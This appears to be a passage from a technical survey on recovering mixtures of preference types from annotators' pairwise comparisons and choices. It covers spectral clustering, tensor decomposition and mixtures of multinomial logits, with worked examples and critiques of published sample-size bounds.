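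The proof supports even less than this. An earlier lemma bounds the total squared error of the rank-K table by 512 pK max{n, m} (log m)³. Dividing by τ²/4, as the counting argument requires, gives a bound of 2048 K max{n, m} log n (log m)³/(pn²) mistakes. The printed bound is smaller by a factor of 4(log m)², which is 191 for 1,000 people. With the larger bound and two types, the condition can't hold until there are about 31,000 people and as many items. Sharper results on random matrices would probably restore the logarithmic factors in the printed bound, though with a different constant. The version that Wu and colleagues published at the SIGMETRICS conference is two pages long and omits the proof.

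The distance τ is also too large for realistic sizes. With 1,000 items it equals 0.38pn, but two types with b = 5 are only about 0.32pn apart after the sample split, so step 4 would put both into one group. In theory any constant multiple of τ works, but the experiments use k-means instead.

The theorem's scaling is therefore useful because it shows that pooling people's answers can replace asking each person about most of the items, but developers can't use the theorem to work out how many annotators to hire. The simulations are a better guide to that. In one set, 120 people of one, two, four or eight types each judged about 357 pairs, or 5% of the possible pairs of 120 items. The estimated scores were close to the true ones whenever the algorithm used the right number of groups, even though the printed condition for two types would require about 300 times as many answers.

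Using too few groups merged types and gave large errors. One or two extra groups did little harm, but many extra groups left too few people in each. Wu and colleagues suggest increasing the number of groups step by step and choosing the number at which the estimated scores change least from the previous step. All these simulations draw their data from the assumed model. Also, 357 answers is about twice as many as the average MultiPref annotator gave.

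### Where it breaks down

Assigning individuals to types is unreliable when each person gives few answers, as in the earlier 0.6/0.4 example. For two known types with scores spread over a range of 5 on 100 items, a normal approximation suggests that using ten randomly chosen answers per person would misplace about 8% of people, and using three would misplace about 20%. Methods that estimate the types without assigning people to them avoid this problem.

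Small types can disappear in the rank-K step, which keeps the strongest K directions whether they come from types or from noise. By a rough estimate from a standard threshold in random matrix theory, for scores like those above, a type's direction can stand out from the noise only if the type has more than about 2.5√(mn)/ℓ members. With 1,000 people, 100 items and ten answers each, the threshold is about 80 people, so a type with 50 members (5%) would be lost. With 100 answers each, the threshold falls to about eight. Sample splitting doubles both figures. The theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the groups are equal in size.

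Types that differ on only a few items are also hard to separate. The theorem assumes that every score is drawn at random, so the types differ on practically all items. In the earlier example, if the types differ on only five of the 100 items, the distance between them falls from 6.4 to about 1.4, while the noise stays at 3.1. *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Nguyen and Zhang, 2023) analyses this case for people who rank all n items. The paper assumes that the types are equally common, with random scores on L items and identical scores on the rest. When L grows faster than any power of log n but slower than any power of n, the error bound includes a term for misplaced people that doesn't shrink as more people take part. The term vanishes when L grows at least like some power of n, however small. In simulations with L = 5 and n = 100, the spectral groups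 still gave expectation-maximization a better starting point than random values did.

A fourth problem arises when people don't judge random pairs. If one batch of annotators judges items 1 to 50 and another judges items 51 to 100, their net-win vectors have zeros in different places. The algorithm would then separate the batches even if everyone had the same preferences. This can happen in RLHF data sets where each annotator sees different prompts.

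### Sharper bounds since 2022

Newer results give much better error rates when everyone answers the same questions. They build on *Leave-one-out Singular Subspace Perturbation Analysis for Spectral Clustering* (Zhang and Zhou, 2022), which proves that the share of misplaced points can fall exponentially with the squared distance between groups. The noise in a person's answers affects the directions that the algorithm uses to place that person, which complicates the analysis. Zhang and Zhou address this by showing that these directions are close to the ones computed without that person, which are independent of that person's noise.

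Lyu and Gu (2025), in *Spectral Clustering with Likelihood Refinement for High-dimensional Latent Class Recovery*, apply spectral clustering to yes/no questions. Their model gives each type its own probability of answering "yes" to each question. It doesn't assume a Bradley–Terry formula, so it applies directly to comparisons from a small shared pool. If these probabilities differ by δ between types on every question, slightly more than 2 log m/δ² questions are enough to place all m people correctly with high probability. For 1,000 people, this is about 22 questions when the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and about 345 when they are 0.6 and 0.4. The result is asymptotic and requires every type to have at least a fixed fraction of the average number of members per type.

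Lyu and Gu then refine the spectral groups by using them to estimate each type's answer probabilities and moving every person to the type under which their answers are most likely. A version with sample splitting achieves the best possible worst-case error rate, up to lower-order terms in the exponent. The refinement helps most when answers are lopsided. If the types say "yes" 99% and 90% of the time, a "no" is strong evidence for the second type, but ordinary distances give it no special weight. For such questions, the refinement makes the exponent in the error guarantee about 4.5 times as large. The exponent barely changes for probabilities of 0.545 and 0.455, which are equally far apart.

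Their rule for choosing K needs more data than these examples suggest. It counts the singular values of the answer table (the strengths of its directions) that exceed 2.01(√m + √ℓ). Suppose 1,000 people answer 20 questions and belong to two equally large types, each of which says "yes" with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.1 on the other half. The largest singular value is about 71 and the cutoff is 72.5, so the rule finds no types. It needs about 35 questions to find both.

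Both results assume a full table of answers. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Latent Class Models with Ordinal Categorical Data* (2026) has a spectral clustering bound that allows most entries to be zero. With yes/no answers and randomly chosen questions, its model still applies if we code unasked questions as zero. If the types are balanced, there are more people than questions, and the answer probabilities are well separated, the bound on the share of people put in the wrong group is of order K³ log m divided by the number of "yes" answers per person. This is the same slower kind of rate that Wu and colleagues have, in which doubling the answers only halves the bound.

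*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) covers comparisons that a developer has already collected, and drops the assumptions that K is known and that the answers cover all features evenly. The method describes each response by d known features and estimates each person's weights on those features, with a margin of error that depends on the feature direction the person's answers cover worst. It pools two people's answers only if their estimates differ by less than a cutoff, even after allowing for both margins. A looser cutoff brings in more data but also more answers from people with different preferences, and the paper's error bound has a term for each effect.

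When people have given few answers, the margins are wide and the method pools nobody, which is safer than forming wrong groups. But the theoretical margins are so wide that, with 100 people and 95% confidence, no two people can be pooled until each has given at least about 1,500 comparisons per feature. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues ran experiments with 10% to 100% of each person's answers, on data that included Reddit TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They report that the reward lost by not choosing each person's best response was 61% lower than with k-means groups, and that the advantage was clearest when answers were scarce.

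## Tensor decomposition of linked answers

Oh and Shah's algorithm averages products of people's linked answers over the whole population. From those averages, its first phase estimates how each type answers each comparison and how common that type is. Its second phase turns the estimated answers into item scores. The algorithm doesn't assign people to groups, the step at which spectral clustering fails when people give few answers, so three answers per person can be enough if there are enough people.

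### Moments of coded answers

The developer fixes a pool of N pairs of items, and each person judges ℓ of these pairs, chosen at random. The answer to a pair is +1 if the first item wins, −1 if the second wins and 0 if the person did not see the pair. Type k's profile v_k lists the type's expected answer to each pair in the pool when shown that pair. For example, if type k prefers the first item in a pair with probability 0.9, the entry for that pair is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

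A person's answers are independent given the type. Among people who judged both pair e and pair f, the average product of the two answers therefore estimates the second moment

M₂(e, f) = Σ_k α_k v_k(e) v_k(f),

and the average product of three answers estimates the third moment

M₃(e, f, g) = Σ_k α_k v_k(e) v_k(f) v_k(g).

M₂ is an N × N table, and M₃ is a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers. The algorithm averages over everyone, including zeros, then divides by the chance that a person saw all the relevant pairs. For M₃ that chance is proportional to ℓ(ℓ−1)(ℓ−2), so each person must give at least three answers.

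### Why two answers at a time are not enough

Let A be the matrix whose column k is √α_k v_k, so that M₂ = AAᵀ. For any rotation R of K-dimensional space, (AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ, so replacing the true columns with rotated mixtures of them leaves M₂ unchanged. K(K−1)/2 rotation angles therefore remain undetermined, which is one for two types and three for three.

The average answers give another equation, Σ_k α_k v_k = As, where s lists the square roots of the weights. If we don't know the weights, this equation only determines which weights go with each rotation. If we do know them, it removes K−1 of the open angles. With two types, this leaves only a reflection, which replaces each profile v_k with twice the mean minus v_k. If the two types are equally common, the reflection swaps them, so the mean and M₂ determine both profiles. If their weights are unequal, a second solution can remain.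 With three types, one angle stays open even when we know the weights.

Products of two answers can distinguish the four-item populations discussed earlier, but not the following two. The table gives the probability that each type prefers the first item of each pair.

| Population | Type | Weight | a over b | b over c | c over d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 1 | B | 50% | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
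| 2 | A | 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 2 | B | 20% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

In both populations, the coded answers to the three pairs average 0, 0 and 0.2, and the product of answers to any two different pairs averages 0.16. Asking people the same pair twice wouldn't distinguish the populations, because the averages of those products match too. Assuming the Bradley–Terry formula wouldn't either, since any three probabilities along a chain of four items fit some list of scores. But the product of all three answers averages 0.032 in population 1 and −0.064 in population 2. With about 430 people who judged all three pairs, this difference reaches two standard errors. The distinction matters to a developer because population 1 is evenly split, while population 2 has a mild majority and a minority with strong opposite views.

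### Filling in the missing entries

The data don't show the diagonal entries M₂(e, e), because the square of a +1 or −1 is always 1, whatever the person's type. Jain and Oh (2013), in *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions*, supply the solution, which relies on M₂ having rank K. With a single type, the entry would follow from its neighbours as M₂(e, f) M₂(e, g) / M₂(f, g). With more types, the algorithm uses alternating minimization:

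1. Set the diagonal to zero and take the K leading eigenvectors as a first N × K table U.
2. Find the N × K table V for which UVᵀ best matches the off-diagonal entries.
3. Make V's columns perpendicular and of unit length, use the result as the new U, and repeat.

The final product UVᵀ includes estimates for the diagonal, but this works only if the pool is large enough. With two types and four pairs, a table of rank two depends on seven numbers, but there are only six off-diagonal entries to determine them. With five pairs, the table depends on nine numbers and there are ten off-diagonal entries.

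M₃ has the same gap wherever a pair appears more than once. The algorithm skips these missing entries and searches for a much smaller K × K × K tensor, H, that best reproduces the entries for three different pairs. With 45 pairs and three types, there are 14,190 such entries and only ten distinct unknowns in H. Jain and Oh assumed that every person answers every question, and Oh and Shah extended the analysis to people who answer only ℓ questions.

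### Whitening and the power method

H lives in coordinates that make the second moment as simple as possible. Whitening means choosing an N × K table W for which WᵀM₂W is the identity matrix. Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models*, show what this does to the profiles. The vectors u_k = √α_k Wᵀv_k have length one and are perpendicular to each other, and the third moment becomes

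H = Σ_k (1/√α_k) u_k ⊗ u_k ⊗ u_k,

where ⊗ builds an array from all products of the vectors' entries.

For the two populations above, suppose we already know the diagonal of M₂. One valid W turns a profile into two numbers, 2.5 times its first entry and 5 times the difference between its third and first entries. The types of population 1 then lie along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), and those of population 2 along (0.45, 0.89) and (−0.89, 0.45). Both pairs of axes are perpendicular, but the second is rotated 18 degrees from the first. We can't recover that angle from M₂, because every such pair gives the identity matrix.

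The tensor power method finds the axes from H. It starts from any unit vector x, replaces it by

Σ_k (1/√α_k)(u_k · x)² u_k,

rescales the result to length one and repeats. Squaring makes the largest component grow at the expense of the others. In population 2, starting from (1, 0), the component along type A's axis is half the size of the one along type B's. The ratio falls to 0.125 after one step, 0.008 after two and 0.00003 after three. H stretches type B's axis by a factor λ = 1/√α = 2.236, so the weight is 1/2.236² = 0.2. The formula v_k = λ_k M₂Wu_k then returns the profile (−0.8, −0.8, −0.6), which corresponds to the probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. Subtracting this type's term from H leaves the other type.

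Equally common types cause no difficulty. A matrix with two equal eigenvalues leaves the direction of any combination of the two eigenvectors unchanged. The tensor step turns c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ into a multiple of c₁²u₁ + c₂²u₂, which changes the direction of every mixture except those with c₁ = c₂. Anandkumar and colleagues prove that the starting points from which the method fails have measure zero.

Because of sampling noise, an estimated H usually has no exact decomposition into perpendicular axes. The robust version of the method therefore tries many random starting points and keeps the one that H stretches most. Suppose the noise in H has size at most ε, and ε is below a constant times the smallest λ_k divided by K. Then the method finds each axis to within 8ε/λ_k and each λ_k to within 5ε.

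The calculation takes little compute. For 4,950 pairs, M₃ would have 121 billion entries, but a program can avoid building it by applying W to each person's answers first, removing the terms in which a pair repeats, and adding up arrays of only K³ numbers.

### From profiles to scores

The first phase never uses the Bradley–Terry formula. The second uses it to turn each type's N pairwise probabilities into n scores, by a method that Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012), in *Rank Centrality*, introduced. Imagine a walker who moves between items:

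1. At item i, pick one of the items that the pool pairs with i, each with probability 1/d_max, where d_max is the largest number of partners any item has. With the remaining probability, stay put.
2. If the walker picked item j, move there with the estimated probability that j beats i. Otherwise stay put.
3. Repeat, and record the share of time spent at each item in the long run.

That share is proportional to the item's strength w_i = exp(θ_i) when the probabilities are exact, because w_i · w_j/(w_i + w_j) does not change when i and j are swapped. Equal traffic therefore flows in both directions between any two items. The logarithms of the shares are the scores, up to a constant.

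Type A of population 2 prefers a to b and b to c with probability 0.6 each, and c to d with probability 0.7. The walker spends 43% of the time at a, 29% at b, 19% at c and 8% at d. An item gains from beating strong opponents, because the walker visits them often and so has more chances to move from them to that item.

In the simulations by Negahban and colleagues with 400 items, the random walk was about as accurate as maximum likelihood. Another advantage here is that Oh and Shah's bound on the final scores holds even when errors are dependent across pairs, as those from the tensor step are. The bound depends only on the total size of the errors in the walk's transition probabilities. The algorithm clips the estimated profile entries to the range from −1 to 1 before it starts the walk.

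### The Oh–Shah theorem

Let s₁ and s_K be the largest and smallest non-zero singular values of M₂, which measure its strength along its strongest and weakest non-zero directions. The theorem has three conditions.

- **Rank.** M₂ has rank K, so no type's profile is a weighted sum of the others.
- **Incoherence.** N ≥ C K^3.5 μ⁶ (s₁/s_K)^4.5, where C is an unspecified constant. The incoherence μ is √(N/K) times the length of the longest row in the table of M₂'s K leading eigenvectors. It is 1 if all pairs contribute equally to telling types apart, and reaches √(N/K) if a single pair carries a whole direction.
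- **Comparison graph.** The graph that links the items paired in the pool is connected, with a positive spectral gap ξ. The gap measures how quickly a walker who steps to a random neighbour forgets the starting point.

For a small enough ε, the algorithm then finds every weight to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, and every type's strengths with a relative error of at most

C √(K α_max s₁ b⁵ d_max² / (α_min ξ² d_min²)) · ε,

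provided that the number of people is at least

m ≥ C · K N⁴ log(N/δ) / (α_min s₁² ε²) · [1/ℓ² + s₁/(ℓN) + K⁴s₁⁴/s_K⁵].

Here b is the largest ratio between two strengths within a type, d_max and d_min are the largest and smallest numbers of partners an item has, and the C's are different constants.

The count of K^3.5 n³ (log n)⁴ people assumes the pool is a random set of about n log n pairs, which makes N³ log N about n³ (log n)⁴. One factor of N arises because errors add up over all N entries of a profile, so ε has to shrink like 1/√N to keep the strengths equally accurate. The other two come from N⁴/s₁² when s₁ is proportional to N, and arise because a person who judges ℓ pairs provides data on only about (ℓ/N)² of the entries of M₂. The log N allows for the largest of many random errors. K³ comes from the weights and the scaling of the error, and the remaining √K comes from the third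 term in the bracket when the pool is as small as the incoherence condition permits. That condition also limits the number of types to about n^(2/7). If the constant is 1, three types require at least 47 items and five require at least 280.

The exponent on K is too low because it was derived by treating s₁ as proportional to N regardless of the number of types. The singular values of M₂ add up to at most N, so if K of them are similar in size, each can't be much larger than N/K. If s₁ is about N/K, the theorem gives K⁴, or more when the pool is near its minimum size.

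The exponent on n, however, is higher than necessary. With K and ℓ fixed and well-separated types, the inequalities in the proof require only about N² log N people, or n² (log n)³. One inequality requires m to grow like N/ε², and another requires it to grow like N² regardless of ε. The last step of the proof replaces both bounds with N²/ε², which adds a factor of N.

For two types and 100 items, the published formula gives five billion people, again with a constant of 1. Doubling the items to 200 multiplies this number by 14, with a factor of 8 from n³ and the rest from the logarithms. The same doubling multiplies the tighter count by 6. Halving s_K with everything else fixed multiplies the third term in the bracket by 32 and the number of pairs required by 23.

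The comparison graph and the range of strengths also matter. If 101 items are arranged in a ring and each is compared only with its two neighbours, ξ is about 0.0005. If each is instead compared with 16 others chosen at random, ξ is about 0.5, which makes the factor 1/ξ² in the number of people about a million times smaller. The factor b⁵ is 32 when no item is favoured over another by more than two to one, and 59,049 when the strongest item beats the weakest 90% of the time.

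### The two-type illustration

Oh and Shah apply the theorem to two equally common types, with strengths drawn independently from the range 1 to 2. The comparison graph is random, and each item has somewhat more than log n partners on average. To estimate the strengths to within a fixed error, about N³ log N people suffice if each judges a fixed number of pairs, and about N² log N if each judges a fixed share of the pool. The drop by a factor of N follows the 1/ℓ scaling mentioned earlier.

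The paper gives an upper bound of 0.02N for s₁ and a lower bound of 0.017N for the second singular value. The lower bound can't be right, because the average squared profile entry in this example is 0.019, which means the two singular values add up to about 0.019N and each is about half of that. The error seems to come from leaving out the weight of ½, and it doesn't change how the paper's final bound grows.

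With 100 items and about 460 pairs, the third term in the bracket is about 3.7, while 1/ℓ² is 0.11 for three answers per person. The third term doesn't contain ℓ, so asking each person more questions barely lowers the bound until the pool has more than about 15,000 pairs. This is probably a weakness of the proof, which bounds the noise in M₃ by the largest value each person could contribute. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, while three answers contain only one, and averaging over more sets should reduce the noise.

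The proof gives an explicit constant for the step that solves for H, which requires N ≥ 144K³(s₁/s_K)². With two types, that means at least 1,152 pairs even when s₁ = s_K, or about all the pairs among 49 items. A pool of ten items has only 45 pairs, far too few for the guarantee, although the algorithm may still work there.

### Where the method fails

Types that agree on most pairs have nearly parallel profiles. Suppose two equally common types hold equally strong views on every pair, agree on 80% of the pairs and take opposite sides on the rest. Then s₁/s_K is 4, and the incoherence condition requires about 500 times as many pairs as for perpendicular profiles. If they agree on 95%, the ratio is 19 and the factor is about 570,000. Annotators who all dislike gibberish and factual errors could easily agree that often, which is another reason to ask about divisive comparisons. In 2013, Jain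 and Oh listed as an open problem whether any efficient algorithm can handle many types without a limit on this ratio.

Exactly opposite types, such as the 0.9/0.1 types from earlier, also fail the rank condition because v and −v lie on the same line. A simpler calculation works for them, in which M₂ gives the profile up to its sign and the average answers give the weights. A type that is indifferent to everything has a profile of zeros and adds nothing to either moment. If the algorithm estimates only the other types, their weights add up to less than one, and the remainder is the indifferent type's share.

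Whitening can't handle more components than dimensions, as *Introduction to Tensor Decompositions and their Applications in Machine Learning (2017)* explains, so it can't recover more types than the number of dimensions their profiles span. For comparisons, the practical limit is lower than the number of pairs, N, because profiles with moderate score gaps lie close to a space of n − 1 dimensions, where n is the number of items. With ten items, a tenth type is very hard to find even though there are 45 pairs. Even three types can be too many. If moderates have a profile halfway between those of two opposed camps, the three profiles span only two dimensions. Anandkumar and colleagues note that combining several observations into one can often restore the rank. Treating two answers as one observation makes the moderates' profile linearly independent of the other two, but the third moment then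 requires six answers per person.

Rare types produce weak directions in M₂. Two types with perpendicular profiles of equal length and weights of 95% and 5% have a ratio s₁/s_K of 19, the same ratio as two equally common types that agree on 95% of pairs. The theorem also divides by the smallest weight, which further raises the number of people needed.

Third moments are also noisier relative to their size than second moments. In the two-type illustration, a typical profile entry is 0.14, so a product of two entries is about 0.019 and a product of three is about 0.0026. Because each person's product of answers is either +1 or −1, measuring one entry of M₂ to within its own size takes about 2,800 people who judged both pairs, and measuring one entry of M₃ takes about 150,000 who judged all three. The algorithm pools many entries, so each one needn't be accurate, but whitening magnifies noise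 along weak directions. Fewer people also contribute to each third-moment entry. In the earlier example of 1,000 people who each judge 10 of 45 pairs, only about 8 people have judged any given three. Noise is much less of a problem for types with strong views, since the product of three profile entries of 0.8 is still 0.51.

Oh and Shah ran no experiments. When a reviewer pointed out that tensor methods are known to be unstable and asked for experiments, they replied that their contribution was theoretical and that experiments were the next step. To choose K, they suggested trying several values and keeping the one that fits best. They also said that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary for identifying the types, so recovery may still be possible when a condition fails.

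### Later tensor methods

Tensor methods have also been used for related models. *Learning Mixtures of Ranking Models (2014)* gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for a mixture of two Mallows models. In this mixture, each type has a central ranking, and other rankings become less likely the more they differ from it. The algorithm works even if the two central rankings are close together, but the paper leaves open the case of more than two types. *Weighted Tensor Decomposition for Learning Latent Variables with Partial Data (2017)* builds on whitening and the power method to handle data with missing entries. *Provable Tensor Methods for Learning Mixtures of Generalized Linear Models (2014)* covers models with features, and *Finite Sample Analysis of Tensor Decomposition for Learning Mixtures of Linear Systems (2024)* studies whitening and the power method for systems that change over time.

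None of these papers reduces the number of people the Oh–Shah theorem requires. Fang and colleagues, in their 2026 survey, still call mixtures of Bradley–Terry models "notoriously difficult to analyze", and the later work they list is mostly about identifiability and other ways of fitting the types. Tensor estimates can still be a useful first step. Anandkumar and colleagues point out that a single Newton step on the likelihood, starting from a moment estimate, often gives an estimator as accurate as possible in large samples.

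## Solving for two types when each person answers once

Tensor methods need three answers from each person. Suppose instead that each person chooses once and leaves no identifier, so we know only what share of the population picks each item from each slate. Then we can't cluster people or average products of the same person's answers.

Slates of different sizes can still reveal types, as in the earlier example of a response with a near-copy. *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits* (Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins, 2018) illustrates this with academic conferences. If 60% of researchers work on computer vision, 60% will choose the vision conference CVPR over the machine-learning conference ICML. When a second machine-learning conference, ICLR, joins the slate, CVPR keeps its 60% and ICML loses about half its share. In a single multinomial logit, a new option takes the same fraction of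 every existing option's share, so CVPR would fall to 43% if ICLR were as strong as ICML.

Chierichetti and colleagues use this idea to build the first polynomial-time algorithm for two equally common types. It queries only slates of two and three items, and each query returns the exact probability that a random person picks each item in the slate.

### Three items

Scale each type's strengths to sum to one, and write a₁, a₂, a₃ for type A and b₁, b₂, b₃ for type B. P(i | S) is the share of people who choose item i from slate S. The slate of three gives the average strengths,

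P(i | 123) = (a_i + b_i)/2,

and each slate of two gives

P(i | ij) = ½ [a_i/(a_i + a_j) + b_i/(b_i + b_j)].

Each of the three pairs gives one free number and the triple gives two, so there are five equations in four unknowns. Chierichetti and colleagues prove that the solution is unique up to swapping the labels of the two types.

As an example, let type A have strengths (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and type B (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The shares are:

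| Slate | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| 1, 2 | 58.3% | 41.7% | – |
| 1, 3 | 55.4% | – | 44.6% |
| 2, 3 | – | 50% | 50% |

The first step in working backwards from the table is to find two items that the same type favours. The odds of item 1 against item 3 are 1.24 in the pair but 1.14 in the triple, and the odds of item 2 against item 3 are 1 in the pair but 0.71 in the triple. Items 1 and 2 each do better against item 3 when the other is absent, so they attract the same people. We call the type that favours both of them A.

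Next, substitute b_i = 2P(i | 123) − a_i into the equation for items 1 and 3. This gives a₁ as a function of a₂:

a₁ = (1 − a₂) · [P(1 | 13) + (P(1 | 13) P(3 | 123) − P(3 | 13) P(1 | 123)) / (a₂ − P(2 | 123))].

With the numbers from the table, this becomes a₁ = (1 − a₂)[0.5536 + 0.0152/(a₂ − 0.25)]. Items 2 and 3 similarly give a₂ = (1 − a₁)[0.5 + 0.05/(a₁ − 0.4)]. We can solve the two equations by trying values of a₂. A guess of 0.29 gives a₁ = 0.66, and the second formula then returns 0.23, which is below the guess. A guess of 0.31 returns 0.36, which is above it. A guess of 0.30 gives a₁ = 0.60 and returns 0.30. The averages then give type B's strengths, and the solution matches the unused pair, since ½(0.6/0.9 + 0.2/0.4) = 58.3%.

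### From three items to n

With more items, the algorithm solves many triples and joins the results. Each triple comes with its own arbitrary naming of the types, so the algorithm needs a way to match them:

1. Pair up all items except item 1, and solve the triple that each pair forms with item 1. This takes about 2n queries.
2. Find two items s and t whose strength ratio differs between the types. If there are none, the population has only one type.
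3. Solve the triple of s, t and each remaining item, which takes about 4n queries.
4. In every triple, call the type with the higher ratio of s to t type A. Rescale each type's strengths so that s has the same strength throughout.

The total is about 6n queries but only about 5n different slates, because step 3 uses the pair s, t every time. For 100 items, that is about 500 of the 166,650 slates with two or three items.

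Choosing the slates one after another matters here because a design that fixes small slates in advance needs on the order of n² queries. Two types may agree on all but two items, and only a slate with both of those items shows whether one type favours both or each type favours one.

### Known but unequal weights

When the types have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, slates of two and three items can fail to distinguish different populations. Chierichetti and colleagues give an example in which all items but one have strength 1. In one population, the special item has strength 4/9 for two thirds of people and 64 for the rest. In the other, it has strength 4 for two thirds and 0 for the rest. Both populations choose it 53.3% of the time from slates of two and 44.4% from slates of three, even though a third of the first population almost always chooses it and a third of the second never does. With slates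 of four, the first population chooses it 40.4% of the time and the second 38.1%.

Tang (2020), in *Learning an Arbitrary Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, shows that such failures are rare when the weights α and 1 − α are known. The slate of all n items gives

a_i = [P(i | all) − (1 − α) b_i]/α,

so only type B's strengths remain unknown. Item 2's share in the slate without item 1 gives b₂ as a function of b₁. Substituting this into item 1's share in the slate without item 2 leaves an equation of degree four in b₁, which normally has at most four solutions.

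One solution is the true value, and dividing it out leaves a cubic. Using item 3 instead of item 2 gives another cubic, and a false solution must satisfy both. Two polynomials share a root only when their resultant, a polynomial in their coefficients, is zero. The resultant is zero only for a measure-zero set of true strengths. That set is hard to describe, since one version of the resultant has more than 400,000 terms.

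For the algorithm, Tang assumes that there is some number k for which every mixture on k items is identifiable, and conjectures that k = 4 works. A 2019 theorem by Zhao and Xia already implies this. Their proof uses the identity

P(1 first, 3 second) = P(3 | 234) − P(3 | 1234).

Anyone who chooses item 3 from items 2, 3 and 4 either ranks it first overall or ranks it second behind item 1. Single choices by different people therefore determine how common each top-two ranking is, even though nobody reports a ranking. Together with pairwise comparisons, these frequencies identify two types.

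Tang's algorithm solves for k items and then adds the others using slates of n and n − 1 items, with about 3n queries in total. The theorem states that on the order of n³/ε² answers give every strength a relative error of at most ε if all shares in a slate S are of order 1/|S|. But the proof requires on the order of n³/ε² answers for each of about n slates, so the total is of order n⁴/ε².

Large slates also require many answers because removing one item barely changes the other shares. Removing one of 100 equally popular items raises each remaining share from 1% to 1.01%, and it takes about 4 million answers for that change to reach two standard errors. In practice, annotators would not be asked to choose among 100 responses.

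### Matching frequencies instead of solving equations

Observed frequencies are noisy, so the equations usually have no exact solution. The generalized method of moments instead finds the parameters whose predicted frequencies come closest to the observed ones. A "moment" here is the frequency of an event, such as item 1 being ranked first, not a product of one person's answers.

Zhao and colleagues apply this method to two types who rank four items. Each person still answers once, but with a full ranking. They use 20 events: each item coming first (4), each ordered top two (12) and four complete rankings. In their example, items 3 and 4 take the top two places, in that order, in 3 of 20 rankings. The algorithm compares this frequency of 0.15 with the prediction

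α a₃a₄/(1 − a₃) + (1 − α) b₃b₄/(1 − b₃).

It then chooses the seven free parameters, including the weight, that minimise the sum of the 20 squared differences.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the estimates approach the truth as the number of rankings grows, if all parameters stay above some positive constant. They give no rate, and they assume that the search finds the global optimum. In simulations with up to 2,000 rankings, the method was much faster than expectation-maximization, and more accurate above 1,000 rankings. But they stopped expectation-maximization after 10 or 20 rounds to keep the running times similar, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate expectation-maximization would be at convergence.

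Zhao and Xia extend the method to choices from slates of two, three and four items. With four items, these choices provide 17 free frequencies. They split larger sets into groups of four that share one item, which puts all strengths on the same scale. The types can be matched across groups by weight if their weights differ, but with equal weights the groups need to share a pair of items, like s and t above.

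In practice the method is limited to two types. Zhao and Xia's lower bound on ranking length, given earlier, also applies to choices, so guaranteeing recovery of three types requires choices among at least six responses. Four responses are not enough for this guarantee, even though the slates provide 17 frequencies for only 11 unknowns. The mixtures that cannot be recovered from fewer than six responses might be rare, but it is not known whether six are always enough.

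### How small errors grow

The formula for a₁ divides by a₂ − P(2 | 123), which is half the difference between the two types' strengths for item 2. When the types are similar, this number is close to zero, so dividing by it magnifies any error in the frequencies.

Suppose two equally common types have strengths of (0.433, 0.333, 0.233) and (0.233, 0.333, 0.433). When people choose among all three items, each item gets a third of the choices, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. The only sign of the types is that items 1 and 3 each beat item 2 in 48.8% of comparisons. For one of these pairs, it takes about 7,500 answers for the difference from 50% to reach two standard errors. If the types are half as far apart, the share is 49.7% and it takes about 125,000 answers. The difference from 50% is proportional to the square of the distance between the types, so the number of answers needed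 is inversely proportional to the fourth power of that distance.

Unequal weights create a further problem. The following two populations extend an example from Tang by adding items 3 and 4:

| Population | Type | Weight | Strength of items 1 and 2 (each) | Strength of items 3 and 4 (each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1/3 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| 1 | B | 2/3 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 2 | A | 1/3 | 0.263 | 0.237 |
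| 2 | B | 2/3 | 0.368 | 0.132 |

In population 1, the minority strongly prefers items 1 and 2. In population 2, the minority is almost indifferent and the majority has the stronger preference. The two populations produce identical shares on every slate except {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, where the shares differ by less than 0.08 percentage points. The theorem guarantees that the populations are distinguishable, but telling them apart takes about 1.1 million answers to those two slates.

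Population 2 is nearly the mirror image of population 1 around the average strengths. The same kind of reflection left two solutions for second moments in the previous section.

### Unknown weights and more than two types

If the weights are unknown, a small type with extreme preferences can look much like a larger type with milder ones. The earlier theorems on choices allow for unknown weights but don't give the number of answers needed. Tang says it is unclear how to estimate the weight efficiently from samples, and *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* leaves open whether any algorithm can learn the parameters in polynomial time from a polynomial amount of data.

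Recent work mostly addresses related problems. *Learning Multinomial Logits in O(n log n) time* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2026) covers a single type, for which slates of two are enough. *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates* (2023) gives a polynomial-time way to fit a distribution over rankings to choice frequencies from small slates. The fitted distribution helps predict the population's choices, but it doesn't recover a small set of types. *Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) covers any finite number of types with unknown weights, for yes/no answers that depend on known features. Its identifiability result excludes types that are indifferent to everything and pairs of types that are exact opposites.

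*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits Plackett–Luce mixtures to language-model data and assigns each ranking to a type separately. In its simulations with three or four types, assignments based on pairwise comparisons were no better than chance, while longer rankings recovered the types. Part of this failure is unavoidable because a comparison has only two possible results. Even if we knew K equally common types exactly, we could assign at most 2/K of people correctly, or half when K = 4.

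Li and colleagues lengthen the rankings without asking annotators for more by adding model-written responses and assuming that annotators would rank them last. But their identifiability proof is for rankings in which any response can come first, including the added ones. Because the added responses are assumed to come last for every annotator, their positions provide no information about how annotators differ. Adding them raised ranking accuracy on UltraFeedback from 70.7% to 75.0%, but the "types" in that test were four grading criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, not groups of people.

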